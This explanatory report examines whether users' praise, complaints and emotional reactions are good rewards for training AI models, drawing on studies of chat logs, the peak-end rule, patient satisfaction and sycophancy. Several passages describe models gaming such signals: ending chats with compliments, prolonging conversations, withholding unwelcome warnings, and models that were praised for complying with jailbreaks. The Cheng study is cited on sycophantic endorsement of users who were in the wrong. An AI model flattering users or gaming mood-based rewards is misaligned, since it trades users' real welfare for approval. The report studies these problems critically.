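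Across the full collection, Mixtral found about 174,000 instances of feedback, roughly 15 negative for every positive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, much like Nam and colleagues, attribute the imbalance to the practical use of complaining. This also fits the view that people express themselves to influence a listener.

To test whether the feedback was useful, the researchers trained three small language models on about 8,400 exchanges that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But most of the gain may not have come from the praise, because the original models had not been trained to chat. When the researchers trained the largest model on randomly chosen exchanges instead, three automated judges still preferred it to the original in 64% to 75% of comparisons. Using praised exchanges raised those figures by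 only three to six percentage points.

### When praise rewards the wrong answer

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first for feedback in 109 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose users received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. Negative feedback was common, especially later in a conversation, but praise was rare.

Automatic detection remained poor. With a new set of instructions and worked examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini classified between 42% and 55% of messages correctly, depending on how many categories it had to distinguish. It found only 32% of the praise, and 26% of the messages it labelled as praise were praise. A reward based on these labels would usually go to an answer that nobody had praised. The instructions from Don-Yehiya and colleagues were less accurate overall but much better at finding praise. Because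 praise is so rare, developers can improve a detector's overall accuracy while making it worse at finding the praise they want to reward.

Liu and colleagues then compared requests that led to praise with those that led to complaints and with random ones, using 1,000 of each from both collections. In both, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic, according to an automatic scoring tool. The researchers read some of them and found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request.

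The pattern was clearest in LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many of the praised exchanges were attempts at "jailbreaking", or getting a model to break its safety rules. Users praised the model to encourage it to continue. Requests that led to praise there averaged 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how specific, complex and realistic they were, compared with 0.31 for random requests. In WildChat, requests that led to praise scored slightly above random ones (0.33 against 0.31), perhaps because users were praising good answers to difficult questions.

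People mostly came to the LMSYS site to test and compare models, while WildChat's users were more often trying to get everyday tasks done, so praise may be better evidence of help where people have a real task. The detector's errors also make these comparisons uncertain, because many exchanges in the "praise" group probably contained no praise. Refusals were not a major cause of complaints. They made up less than 3% of answers in every group and were about as common among the answers users praised as among those they criticised.

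Liu and colleagues also got mixed results when they trained two models to produce more answers like those that drew praise and fewer like those that drew complaints. Mistral-7B, which started with very low scores, improved on most tests. Vicuna-7B, which its developers had already trained to chat, hardly changed on a set of short questions and got worse on longer, harder ones. This again suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning to hold a conversation.

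Complaints often contain more information than a score can record. "Label the y-axis" states what to fix, but a sentiment detector might score it as zero. Liu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had criticised, either with or without seeing the criticism, and trained models on the rewritten answers. Using the criticism helped in three of four tests on short questions but hurt in all four tests on harder questions. The researchers suggest that the harder requests were already clear, so a model that had learned to guess at unstated wishes followed them less closely.

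### What sentiment in developers' messages was checked against

Nam and colleagues' detector matched human labels for 75% of sampled messages overall, with 85% agreement for negative messages, 75% for neutral ones and 69% for positive ones. The sampling method suggests that these are percentages of the detector's own labels. If so, a quarter of the messages it labeled neutral did express satisfaction or dissatisfaction in context. Neutral messages made up about 75% of all turns, so the detector would have missed a reaction in about 19% of turns, more than twice the 8% in which it found one.

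The human labels also reflect politeness. The labelling instructions listed "thanks!" and "Great!" as signs of satisfaction, so a developer who thanked the assistant out of habit would count as satisfied. An apology in the assistant's next message counted as evidence of dissatisfaction. The labels did not cover correctness because judging it would have required fully understanding each developer's task.

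They also compared detected sentiment with thumbs up or down ratings in the 32 turns that had both, and the two agreed more often than chance would predict. This helps to show that the detector picks up approval, but a developer might give both a thank-you and a thumbs up out of politeness. Developers with more positive average sentiment over four weeks were also slightly more likely to use the assistant in the next four (a correlation of 0.15). But continued use measures engagement and doesn't establish that the assistant improved anyone's work.

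### Expressive users count for more

People who feel the same may differ in how much they show, partly because of culture and personality. Someone with facial paralysis or Parkinson's disease may barely move their face even when delighted, and someone with depression may feel less pleasure, show less of it, or both. If developers pool everyone's reactions into one reward, these differences can change what the assistant learns.

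Suppose half of an assistant's users are expressive, with an average smile score of 60 out of 100, and half are reserved, with an average of 20. Everyone finds chatty and plain answers equally pleasing. But the assistant imitates its users' style, so expressive users get chatty answers 80% of the time and reserved users get them 20% of the time. Chatty answers will average 52 (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20) and plain ones 28. A reward model trained on these scores will wrongly learn that chatty answers please people more.

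Comparing two reactions from the same user would avoid this problem, but a user normally sees only one answer. Developers can approximate this comparison by subtracting each user's average score from their individual scores. If an expressive user averages 60 and a reserved user averages 20, those scores both become 0, which removes the false advantage of chatty answers.

But people also differ in how much their expressions change when their feelings do, and subtracting a baseline doesn't correct for that. Suppose expressive users enjoy chatty answers more than plain ones, by 1 point on a ten-point scale of pleasure, while reserved users enjoy plain answers more, by 3 points. For each extra point of pleasure, expressive users' smile scores rise by 10 points and reserved users' by 2. Suppose also that everyone's pleasure varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 2 points. The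 standard deviation of smile scores is then 20 points for expressive users and 4 for reserved users.

| Advantage of plain answers | Expressive users | Reserved users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pleasure | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| In smile score, with or without baselines subtracted | −10 | +6 | −2 |
| In smile score, divided by each user's own variation | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

Plain answers give users more pleasure on average, but chatty answers get higher smile scores. This is because expressive users slightly prefer chatty answers, and their smiles affect the average more than those of reserved users, who strongly prefer plain ones. Subtracting each user's baseline doesn't change which style scores higher, since it takes the same amount off that user's score for both styles. Dividing each user's scores by that user's own variation correctly ranks plain answers first.

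Some evidence suggests that rescaling can work. Cowen and colleagues made American and Japanese facial expressions much more comparable by rescaling them within each country. According to Hume AI's account of that study, the same facial movements went with similar feelings in both countries (the patterns correlated at 0.84). But correcting for each country ignores differences within it. Display rules also vary among ethnic groups in the United States, according to the Maricopa textbook, and people within any group differ too.

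Correcting for each person is harder because much of the variation in their scores is unrelated to feeling. If bad lighting and detector errors add random variation with a standard deviation of 20 points to everyone's scores, the total standard deviation becomes about 28 points for expressive users and 20 for reserved ones. The average advantage of plain answers falls from +0.5 to −0.03, so the reward slightly favours chatty answers again. Reserved users lose most because the errors are much larger than their changes in expression.

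Developers also need many reactions to estimate a user's baseline. If a user's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average of four reactions has a standard error of 10 points, and reducing that to 2 points takes 100 reactions. Baselines for new and occasional users would be unreliable, and developers would have to keep a record of everyone else's emotional reactions.

Subtracting a user's baseline can also remove evidence of real harm. For example, an assistant might keep describing buttons by their colour to a blind user. If this frustrates the user in every conversation, frustration becomes their baseline, and subtracting it gives them an average score of zero, the same as a user whom the assistant always helps. Developers can't tell from expressions alone whether a user's baseline is low because they show little emotion, because they feel low for other reasons, or because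 the assistant constantly fails them.

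## Is the feeling of the moment the same as the feeling remembered?

Even if a detector could read feelings perfectly, developers would still have to decide which feelings to reward. Suppose the woman with the café plan spends half an hour happily discussing menus and furniture with an assistant. In the last few minutes, it adds up her costs and advises her not to sign the lease. A record of her feelings would show mostly pleasure, but the next day she might well tell a friend that the conversation was awful.

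Existing methods measure feelings at different times. GELI starts from a rating people gave after a call, and RLVER rewards the simulated user's feeling at the end of the conversation. A camera could score feelings throughout.

### Sums and verdicts

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Wakker and Sarin supplied the usual vocabulary in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). They call how good or bad someone feels at a given moment "instant utility". The sum of these moments over an experience is its "total utility", and the person's later judgment of the experience is its "remembered utility". Writers often call the sum "experienced utility" and contrast it with remembered utility, but the 1997 paper uses "experienced utility" more broadly, for pleasure and pain in general, as opposed to the weight an outcome has in someone's choices.

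To show why choices can't be used to measure feelings, the paper describes a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is equally likely to use either toaster, and his choices show no preference even though one of them hurts him.

The total utility of an experience is

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the feeling at time t, with zero as neutral, and v rescales the feelings so that adding them makes sense. Kahneman and colleagues prove that total utility must take this form if three conditions hold. Adding a stretch of neutral time makes no difference to the total, improving any moment never makes the whole worse, and replacing one stretch with a better one always improves the whole. It follows that the order of the moments doesn't matter. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth had imagined a machine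 that would trace a person's pleasure as a continuous curve, so that the area under the curve would be their quantity of happiness. A reward that scored a user's face throughout a conversation would be a crude version of this machine.

### Choosing more pain

People's memories don't work like this. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the students kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15 °C. Half the students did the short trial first. The researchers then asked the students which trial they would rather repeat.

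The long trial contained all the pain of the short one and more, yet 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose it. The students reported their discomfort throughout, on a scale from 0 to 14. Discomfort averaged about 8.4 after a minute in both trials, then fell by 2.65 points during the long trial's extra 30 seconds, which were still unpleasant. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a repeat of the experiment without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

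On average, the students judged correctly which trial was longer, so they hadn't simply forgotten how long each one lasted. But most said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, which can't be right. When people in other experiments compared descriptions of a long and a short trial side by side, they almost always chose the short one.

Kahneman explains this by the peak-end rule, under which people judge an experience by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one. For the 21 students who noticed the change, discomfort was about 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If the worst moment came at about 60 seconds, the short trial scores (8.5 + 8.5)/2 = 8.5, and the long trial scores (8.5 + 4.4)/2, or about 6.5.

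The peak-end rule also works for pleasant experiences. Kahneman and colleagues summarise a study in which viewers rated short films continuously as they watched, then gave each film an overall rating. The average of the peak and final moments' ratings had a mean correlation with the overall rating of 0.77 for pleasant films and 0.69 for unpleasant ones. Tripling a film's length made almost no difference to its overall rating.

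In a 1996 study by Redelmeier and Kahneman, patients undergoing a colonoscopy at a Toronto hospital rated their pain every minute and later judged the procedure as a whole. The average of their worst pain and their pain at the end had a correlation of 0.67 with their overall rating. The length of the procedure had a correlation of only 0.03 with that rating, even though it ranged from 4 to 69 minutes.

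The doctors' own judgements of how much patients had suffered followed the same pattern. In another experiment, people read a series of discomfort ratings, supposedly from someone else, with one rating for every five minutes. They considered the series 2, 5, 8 much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second series only adds five more minutes of discomfort. Annotators who read whole conversations and grade how the user felt may therefore give too much weight to the endings.

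### A gentler ending for patients

If endings shape memory, doctors could give patients a better memory of a colonoscopy by making it end more gently. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested this with 682 patients in *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003). For a randomly selected half, doctors left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before.

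Those patients reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 compared with 2.5 out of 10) and remembered slightly less discomfort overall (4.4 compared with 4.9). Over a median follow-up of 5.3 years, 53% of them returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and what the doctors had found. The trial is therefore good evidence that the end of a procedure affects how patients remember it, but weak evidence that it affects whether they return.

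The study also provides less support for the peak-end rule than its main result suggests. Patients' average pain had a correlation of 0.56 with what they remembered, compared with 0.44 for the worst moment and 0.33 for the last three minutes. If the worst and last moments were unrelated, the best weighted combination of the two would have a correlation of √(0.44² + 0.33²), or 0.55. They were probably related, so the combined correlation would be lower. A few mild minutes at the end also reduce the average, so a patient who remembered only the average would still have rated the gentler procedure as less unpleasant.

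The best summary of the wider evidence, *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), supports this. It combined 174 results and found an average correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end average and people's later judgements. By Dunlap's formula, a correlation of that size means the two would rank about 70% of pairs of experiences in the same order. The peak-end average predicted later judgements better than the beginning, the least intense moment or the trend, and the result held across all the conditions the researchers examined. Duration had essentially no effect on those judgements.

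But the plain average of all the moments predicted memory about as well as the peak-end average. The two averages are often similar, because someone who enjoys most of a day usually enjoys its best and last moments too. They differ when an experience ends very differently from how it began. Some researchers doubt that endings get special weight at all. The subtitle of a paper by Tully and Meyvis, cited by Alaybek and colleagues, describes endings as "not inherently over-weighted". The firmer conclusion is that people don't add up their feelings from each moment, since a sum would grow with duration.

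Kahneman and colleagues point out that their early experiments all used short episodes in which people were passive, and that none combined pleasant and unpleasant moments. A user takes an active part in a conversation with an assistant, and the conversation may well combine both kinds of moment, so applying the peak-end rule to it is partly guesswork.

### Why memory matters for behaviour

Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, studied which feelings determine whether people want to repeat an experience. Before their spring holiday, 41 students predicted how much they would enjoy it. During the holiday, a handheld computer prompted them at seven random times a day to report how they felt. They rated the holiday again a few days after returning and about four weeks after it. A week after that, they said whether they would take the same holiday again.

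Enjoyment during the holiday was closely related to remembered enjoyment. But when the researchers analysed prediction, experience and memory together, only memory predicted the wish to go again, even though the measure of experience averaged dozens of reports and was much more reliable than the measure of memory. Students' expectations, as well as what they had felt at the time, affected what they remembered. They remembered both more pleasure and more unpleasantness than they had reported, perhaps because they forgot the many neutral moments.

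The study was small and measured a stated wish rather than an actual choice. The students also reported their memories and their wish within about a week of each other, long after the holiday, so a change of mind since the trip could have influenced both answers. The colonoscopy trial provides some evidence about actual choices. The pain patients reported during the procedure didn't predict whether they returned, but their memory of the procedure did. Of those who ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, 45% came back, compared with 64% of those who ranked it the least bad.

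Remembered feeling is more valuable to a company than feeling in the moment, because it probably has more influence on whether a customer comes back. An assistant could therefore become more popular by ending its conversations better, even if users enjoyed them no more than before.

### Two chats, five scoring rules

Suppose a perfect detector scores how a user feels in each quarter of a conversation, from 0 (very bad) to 10 (very good), with 5 as neutral. Chat A scores 8, 8, 8, 3. It might be a pleasant planning session that ends with a serious warning. Chat B scores 4, 4, 4, 8, and might be a frustrating search for a software bug that ends with a fix.

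| Scoring rule | Chat A | Chat B | Better chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.75 | 5 | A |
| Sum of distances from neutral | +7 | 0 | A |
| Peak-end average | 5.5 | 8 | B |
| Last quarter only | 3 | 8 | B |
| Change from first quarter to last | −5 | +4 | B |

Both chats peak at 8, so the peak-end average prefers B purely because of its ending.

Rewarding a model only for the last quarter, as RLVER does, gives it no direct incentive to improve the user's mood before then. The model can learn to persist through a frustrating problem until it finds the fix, which is useful. It can also learn to finish with a compliment, or to keep talking until the user cheers up. Rewarding the change in mood, as the chess-playing robot's designers did, adds a worse incentive, because a model can increase the change by making the user miserable at the start.

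The mean discourages unpleasant moments wherever they come. If the assistant in chat A stopped before giving its warning, the mean would rise from 6.75 to 8. The mean also penalizes extra time that the user mildly enjoys. A fifth stretch at 6 would reduce chat A's mean to 6.6.

A sum avoids that problem only if the developers measure each score from neutral. If they add the raw scores, a fifth stretch at 2, which the user dislikes, raises chat A's total from 27 to 29. The model would then learn to prolong conversations that people want to leave.

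We can apply the same rules to three ways of handling the café plan. The peak is now the score furthest from neutral, because bad news can be the most intense moment.

| Conversation | Feelings by quarter | Mean | Peak-end average | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning at the end | 6, 6, 6, 1 | 4.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Early warning, then cheaper options | 6, 1, 5, 7 | 4.75 | 4 | 7 |
| Praise and no warning | 7, 8, 8, 8 | 7.75 | 8 | 8 |

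The mean is the same wherever the warning comes, while the other two rules score the conversation higher if it comes early. An early warning also makes this conversation better, because the woman has time to ask questions and consider something cheaper, such as a market stall. But all three rules give the highest score to praise with no warning. The choice of rule therefore affects where a model puts bad news, but none of the three rewards the model for including it.

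### Daily feelings and satisfaction with life

People's feelings from moment to moment can also differ from how they judge their lives as a whole. Income is the best-studied example. In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at random moments, which produced over 1.7 million answers, and how satisfied they were with their lives overall. Both measures rose with the logarithm of income, but the correlation was 0.17 for life satisfaction and only 0.09 for momentary feeling. By Dunlap's formula, the richer of two people would be more satisfied with life about 55% of the time and would feel better from moment to moment about 53% of the time.

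In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that people's judgements of their lives kept improving with income, but that their daily feelings stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth later found that daily feelings kept improving above that income too.

The two sides then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) conclude that average happiness keeps rising with the logarithm of income. Happiness levels off above $100,000 only among the least happy 15–20% of people, and among the happiest 30% it rises faster above that level than below it.

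They trace the earlier plateau to the survey's yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Most people with high incomes already gave the most positive answers, so the survey couldn't detect that some were happier than others. Similarly, a detector that records only whether a user smiled would give the same score to a handy recipe and the solution to a year-long legal dispute.

Researchers still disagree about whether emotional well-being levels off at high incomes. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that the joint analysis took its $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it from the data. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, the evidence for any levelling off among unhappy people was weak. Bennedsen (2024), in a reanalysis titled *Income and emotional well-being*, finds evidence of a plateau at around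 $200,000. Arslan notes that data are sparse above that level.

Neither dispute changes the main point for training, which is that income is more closely linked to how people judge their lives than to how they feel in the moment. Both links are weak, and they come from comparisons between people, so they don't show what a pay rise would do for anyone. Killingsworth and colleagues also report that a roughly fourfold difference in income had less than a third as much effect on daily feelings as a headache. If an assistant helped someone negotiate a much better salary, a detector's readings might therefore reflect that person's headaches more than the help.

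### Which measure should count?

Kahneman and his co-authors argue for adding up the feelings of each moment. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) ask readers to imagine a series of painful daily injections. Having nine instead of seven adds the pain of two injections, so each one should count, however the patient remembers the series. Adding up moments also gives early and late ones equal weight, so a small pleasure now doesn't outweigh a larger harm later.

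Critics can object that order matters. A sum gives a conversation that goes 8, 4, 4, 4 the same value as one that goes 4, 4, 4, 8, but many people would prefer the one that improves. Kahneman and colleagues can reply that hope, relief and disappointment are feelings too, so a correct record of the moments already includes them. This answers the objection only if people value improvement because of how it feels, and some may also want a conversation, or a life, to improve for its own sake.

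The case for the person's own verdict is that people should decide what is good for them. Someone who has tried two options is normally the best judge of which to repeat, and most of the students who had tried both cold-water trials chose the longer one. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, considers the dilemma of a doctor who can prolong a patient's pain so that it ends more gently. The patient suffers more but judges the whole episode less bad. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for the sake of a better memory, but they concede that it may be hard to say which preference should count.

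Remembering an experience can also bring pleasure or pain, which should count along with what the person felt at the time. But *Forgetting to remember our experiences*, a 2017 study, found that people look back on their experiences less than they expect to, because they forget. This weakens the argument that a good memory makes up for an unpleasant experience.

The choice looks less stark once we separate a person's first verdict from their considered judgement. The students chose the long trial from memory, but people who saw both options laid out nearly always preferred less pain. Users usually rate an assistant straight after a conversation, so the rating reflects their memory of how the conversation felt. The woman with the café plan could make a considered judgement only after she had checked the figures, and perhaps not until she had seen how similar cafés fared. If she then thanked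 the assistant for its warning, her thanks would be much stronger evidence that it had helped than her earlier anger was that it had done harm.

Desire and objective list theories imply that even considered judgements and summed feelings may leave out part of welfare. Kahneman and colleagues say that their theory applies only where someone has already decided that pleasure and pain are a relevant standard, and that this standard doesn't cover everything people care about.

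Even if welfare is just the sum of a person's feelings over time, the sum has to cover the right period. Suppose the honest advice makes the woman feel 4 points worse than neutral for ten minutes, a total of 40 point-minutes. If the flattering answer leads to two years of debt, and the debt makes her feel 1 point worse than neutral for just one hour a week, the total is 6,240 point-minutes. A reward based only on her feelings during the conversation would include the first total but not the second.

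## Do users who respond warmly to an assistant end up better off?

If the woman with the café plan takes the assistant's advice and doesn't sign the lease, nobody will know how her café would have done. Most advice has this problem, which makes it hard to check whether people who welcomed it ended up better off than people who resented it. But researchers can measure the outcomes of some services. A physics teacher can give a test at the end of a lesson, and health researchers can find out which patients have died.

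### Students who learned more but felt they had learned less

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. For two classes late in the semester, the researchers randomly divided the students between two rooms. In one room, an instructor gave a polished lecture and solved example problems while the students filled in the answers on a handout. In the other, the students first tried the same problems in small groups, and then the instructor gave them the same solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class.

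After each class, the students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question test. The test's author had not seen the teaching materials. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower.

The students received the same material in two ways, which is the kind of comparison that training depends on. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, a student from the active class would outscore one from the lecture about 63% of the time but report having learned more only about 35% of the time. A reward model trained on the students' reports would therefore score lectures higher, and collecting more reports would reinforce the error.

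Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of the students to find out why. All but one had found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion in the active class. They had taken the extra effort as a sign that they weren't learning. Students who already knew more physics judged their learning somewhat more accurately. People tend to ask assistants about things they don't know, so they may be poor judges of how much they have learned from the answers.

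Such feelings can change. In another course, an instructor spent 20 minutes early in the semester explaining why active classes feel less effective than they are. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said their opinion of the method had improved, although some opinions might have improved without the talk. The experiment itself tested students only minutes after each class, so it doesn't show how much they remembered months later.

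### Satisfied patients

The best-known medical study is far larger but much harder to interpret. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) used a national survey in which 51,946 American adults rated their health care, mostly on how well their doctors listened and explained things. The researchers looked at the care these people received in the following year and, for 36,428 of them, counted deaths over an average of 3.9 years.

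They then compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied quarter, adjusting for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of medical care. The most satisfied patients had 8.8% higher health care costs and 12% higher odds of a hospital stay. They also died at a 26% higher rate (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

One possible explanation is that patients ask for tests and drugs they don't need, and doctors please them by agreeing. Unnecessary treatment can do harm. Another is that seriously ill people depend more on their doctors and feel more grateful to them. Fenton and colleagues found evidence against the second explanation. The most satisfied patients reported better health than the least satisfied, and the difference in death rates grew to 44% when the researchers left out patients who had at least three chronic diseases and rated their own health as poor.

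This doesn't rule out the objection, because the survey's list of eight chronic diseases did not include cancer. A cancer patient with an attentive specialist could report high satisfaction and still be more likely to die, and adjusting for self-rated health and spending would only partly correct for that. The size of the effect is also suspicious. In a commentary quoted in an online discussion, *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, the physician Brenda Sirovich points out that the excess in deaths is much larger than the effect on more immediate outcomes, such as hospital stays. If overtreatment were killing people, we would expect a larger difference in treatment. In *Satisfied to Death*, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) also suggest methodological reasons why patients who report better experiences might have higher death rates.

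However, a study by Harvard researchers found that hospitals with more satisfied patients had lower death and readmission rates, according to Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* Perhaps well-run hospitals both please their patients and keep more of them alive. The two studies can both be right because one compares patients and the other compares hospitals. Neither shows whether the same patient would do better with the more pleasing of two treatments.

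Fenton and colleagues also cite evidence on what happens when satisfaction becomes a target, which is closer to the situation in AI training. Doctors whose pay depended more on patients' satisfaction were more likely to provide discretionary services, such as advanced scans for acute back pain. Honest answers need not be unpopular, however. Earlier studies found that doctors could refuse a request without losing the patient's goodwill if they addressed the concern behind it, although these conversations took longer.

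### When a worse reaction goes with a better result

A user's reaction can reflect only the effects an answer has had by the time they react. Even a perfect detector of emotion would therefore measure only the difference between two answers' immediate effects, such as pleasure or relief. The difference in the user's welfare also includes the answers' later effects.

If later effects vary k times as much as immediate ones, and the two have a correlation of c, the correlation between N and welfare is

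(1 + kc) / √(1 + k² + 2kc).

For later effects that vary twice as much as immediate ones (k = 2), this formula and Dunlap's give the following results:

| Correlation between immediate and later effects | Correlation between reaction and welfare | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 77% |
| 0 | 0.45 | 65% |
| −0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.8 | −0.45 | 35% |

Delay alone therefore weakens the signal without reversing it. When later effects are unrelated to immediate ones, the answer that gets the warmer reaction is still the better one 65% of the time, because the immediate effect is itself part of the user's welfare. The signal reverses when later effects are large and whatever makes an answer unpleasant also makes it useful. In the physics class, the students learned through the effort of struggling with problems they couldn't yet solve. In the café example, the figures that upset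 the woman could also save her money.

For many requests, such as one for a working spreadsheet formula, the immediate and later effects match. A developer who wanted to use emotional reactions would need to distinguish these requests from ones like the lease, where the effects differ.

### Advice that takes the user's side

When people ask for advice about quarrels, those who respond warmly may well end up worse off, because people enjoy hearing that they were right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. They first tested 11 language models on requests for personal advice and on descriptions of bad behaviour. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. In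 a test on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half got a chatbot that took their side, about as often as commercial models do, and half got one that didn't. Afterwards, all participants answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the sycophantic replies.

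| Rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

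A reward model trained on these quality ratings would learn to favor responses that take the user's side, even though the difference in ratings may look small. For the real conflicts, the width of the confidence interval implies that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If so, in a random pair of people, one from each group, the person who talked to the sycophantic chatbot would give the higher rating about 59% of the time. By the same reasoning, the person who talked to the critical chatbot would be more willing to repair the relationship about 57% of the time.

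It is less certain that this makes users worse off, because Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, not what happened to their relationships. Reddit readers had judged the person to be in the wrong in the imagined disputes, but nobody independently judged the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition. When the researchers tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval.

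In the first experiment, half the replies of each kind had a warm, humanlike style and half had a machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This suggests that the harm comes from endorsing the user's behaviour and not from sounding kind. A user's smile doesn't show whether they are reacting to the endorsement or to the kind tone.

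Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about AI advice. In the experiment, 1,500 people made decisions in 30 settings, including moral questions and strategic games. The AI flattered participants and favoured what they were already inclined to do. Its advice still moved them away from their initial leanings on average, contrary to what most experts in an accompanying survey had predicted. More sycophantic versions of the AI had a weaker effect, and participants did not prefer them.

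Schwardmann's findings about decisions are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. Schwardmann compared people's choices after advice with their initial leanings, while Cheng and colleagues compared sycophantic advice with critical advice. A flattering adviser can still mention facts that the user hadn't considered, so its advice may be better than none but worse than honest advice. The two studies' findings about what people prefer do conflict, perhaps partly because a quarrel with a friend involves a person's self-image, while many of the decisions in Schwardmann's study didn't. If so, users' reactions will be a worse guide to good advice on personal matters than on other decisions.

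A smaller experiment on personal matters fits this explanation. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026) describes an October 2026 study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. Those who got a validating chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer, more developed messages. The third, an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions, had much the same effects as the validating one.

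Unlike the physics students, people in Hall and Hart's experiment noticed that the harder conversation had taught them something, but they still preferred the easier one. Asking users what they learned may therefore sometimes identify a useful answer that they didn't enjoy, but it isn't reliable, because it would have failed with the physics students. Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned and how much effort they put into their messages, but not whether anyone's relationship improved.

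### A month with ChatGPT

The effects of a single conversation may fade or build up, so researchers have also followed people for several weeks. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest such trials, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

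Across all the groups, loneliness fell very slightly (a coefficient of −0.02 on a scale from 1 to 4), but people also socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and those who dropped out may have fared differently.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of a month. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so this is only a correlation. People who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more tended to become less sociable during the month (−0.22). Isolation may lead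 people to use chatbots, chatbots may isolate people, or both.

People were randomly assigned to use voice or text. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that those who used a voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent at the end than those who typed. But the voices led people to talk for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for something the chatbot changed can create or hide a difference, even with random assignment. The safest reading is that an expressive voice did no obvious harm in a month of light use.

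Phang and colleagues also built 25 classifiers that use a language model to look for emotional cues in conversations, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection, and ran them on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Most users, including most heavy users of voice mode, rarely triggered the classifiers, but a small group triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations. Users who said in a survey that they considered ChatGPT a friend showed more of these cues.

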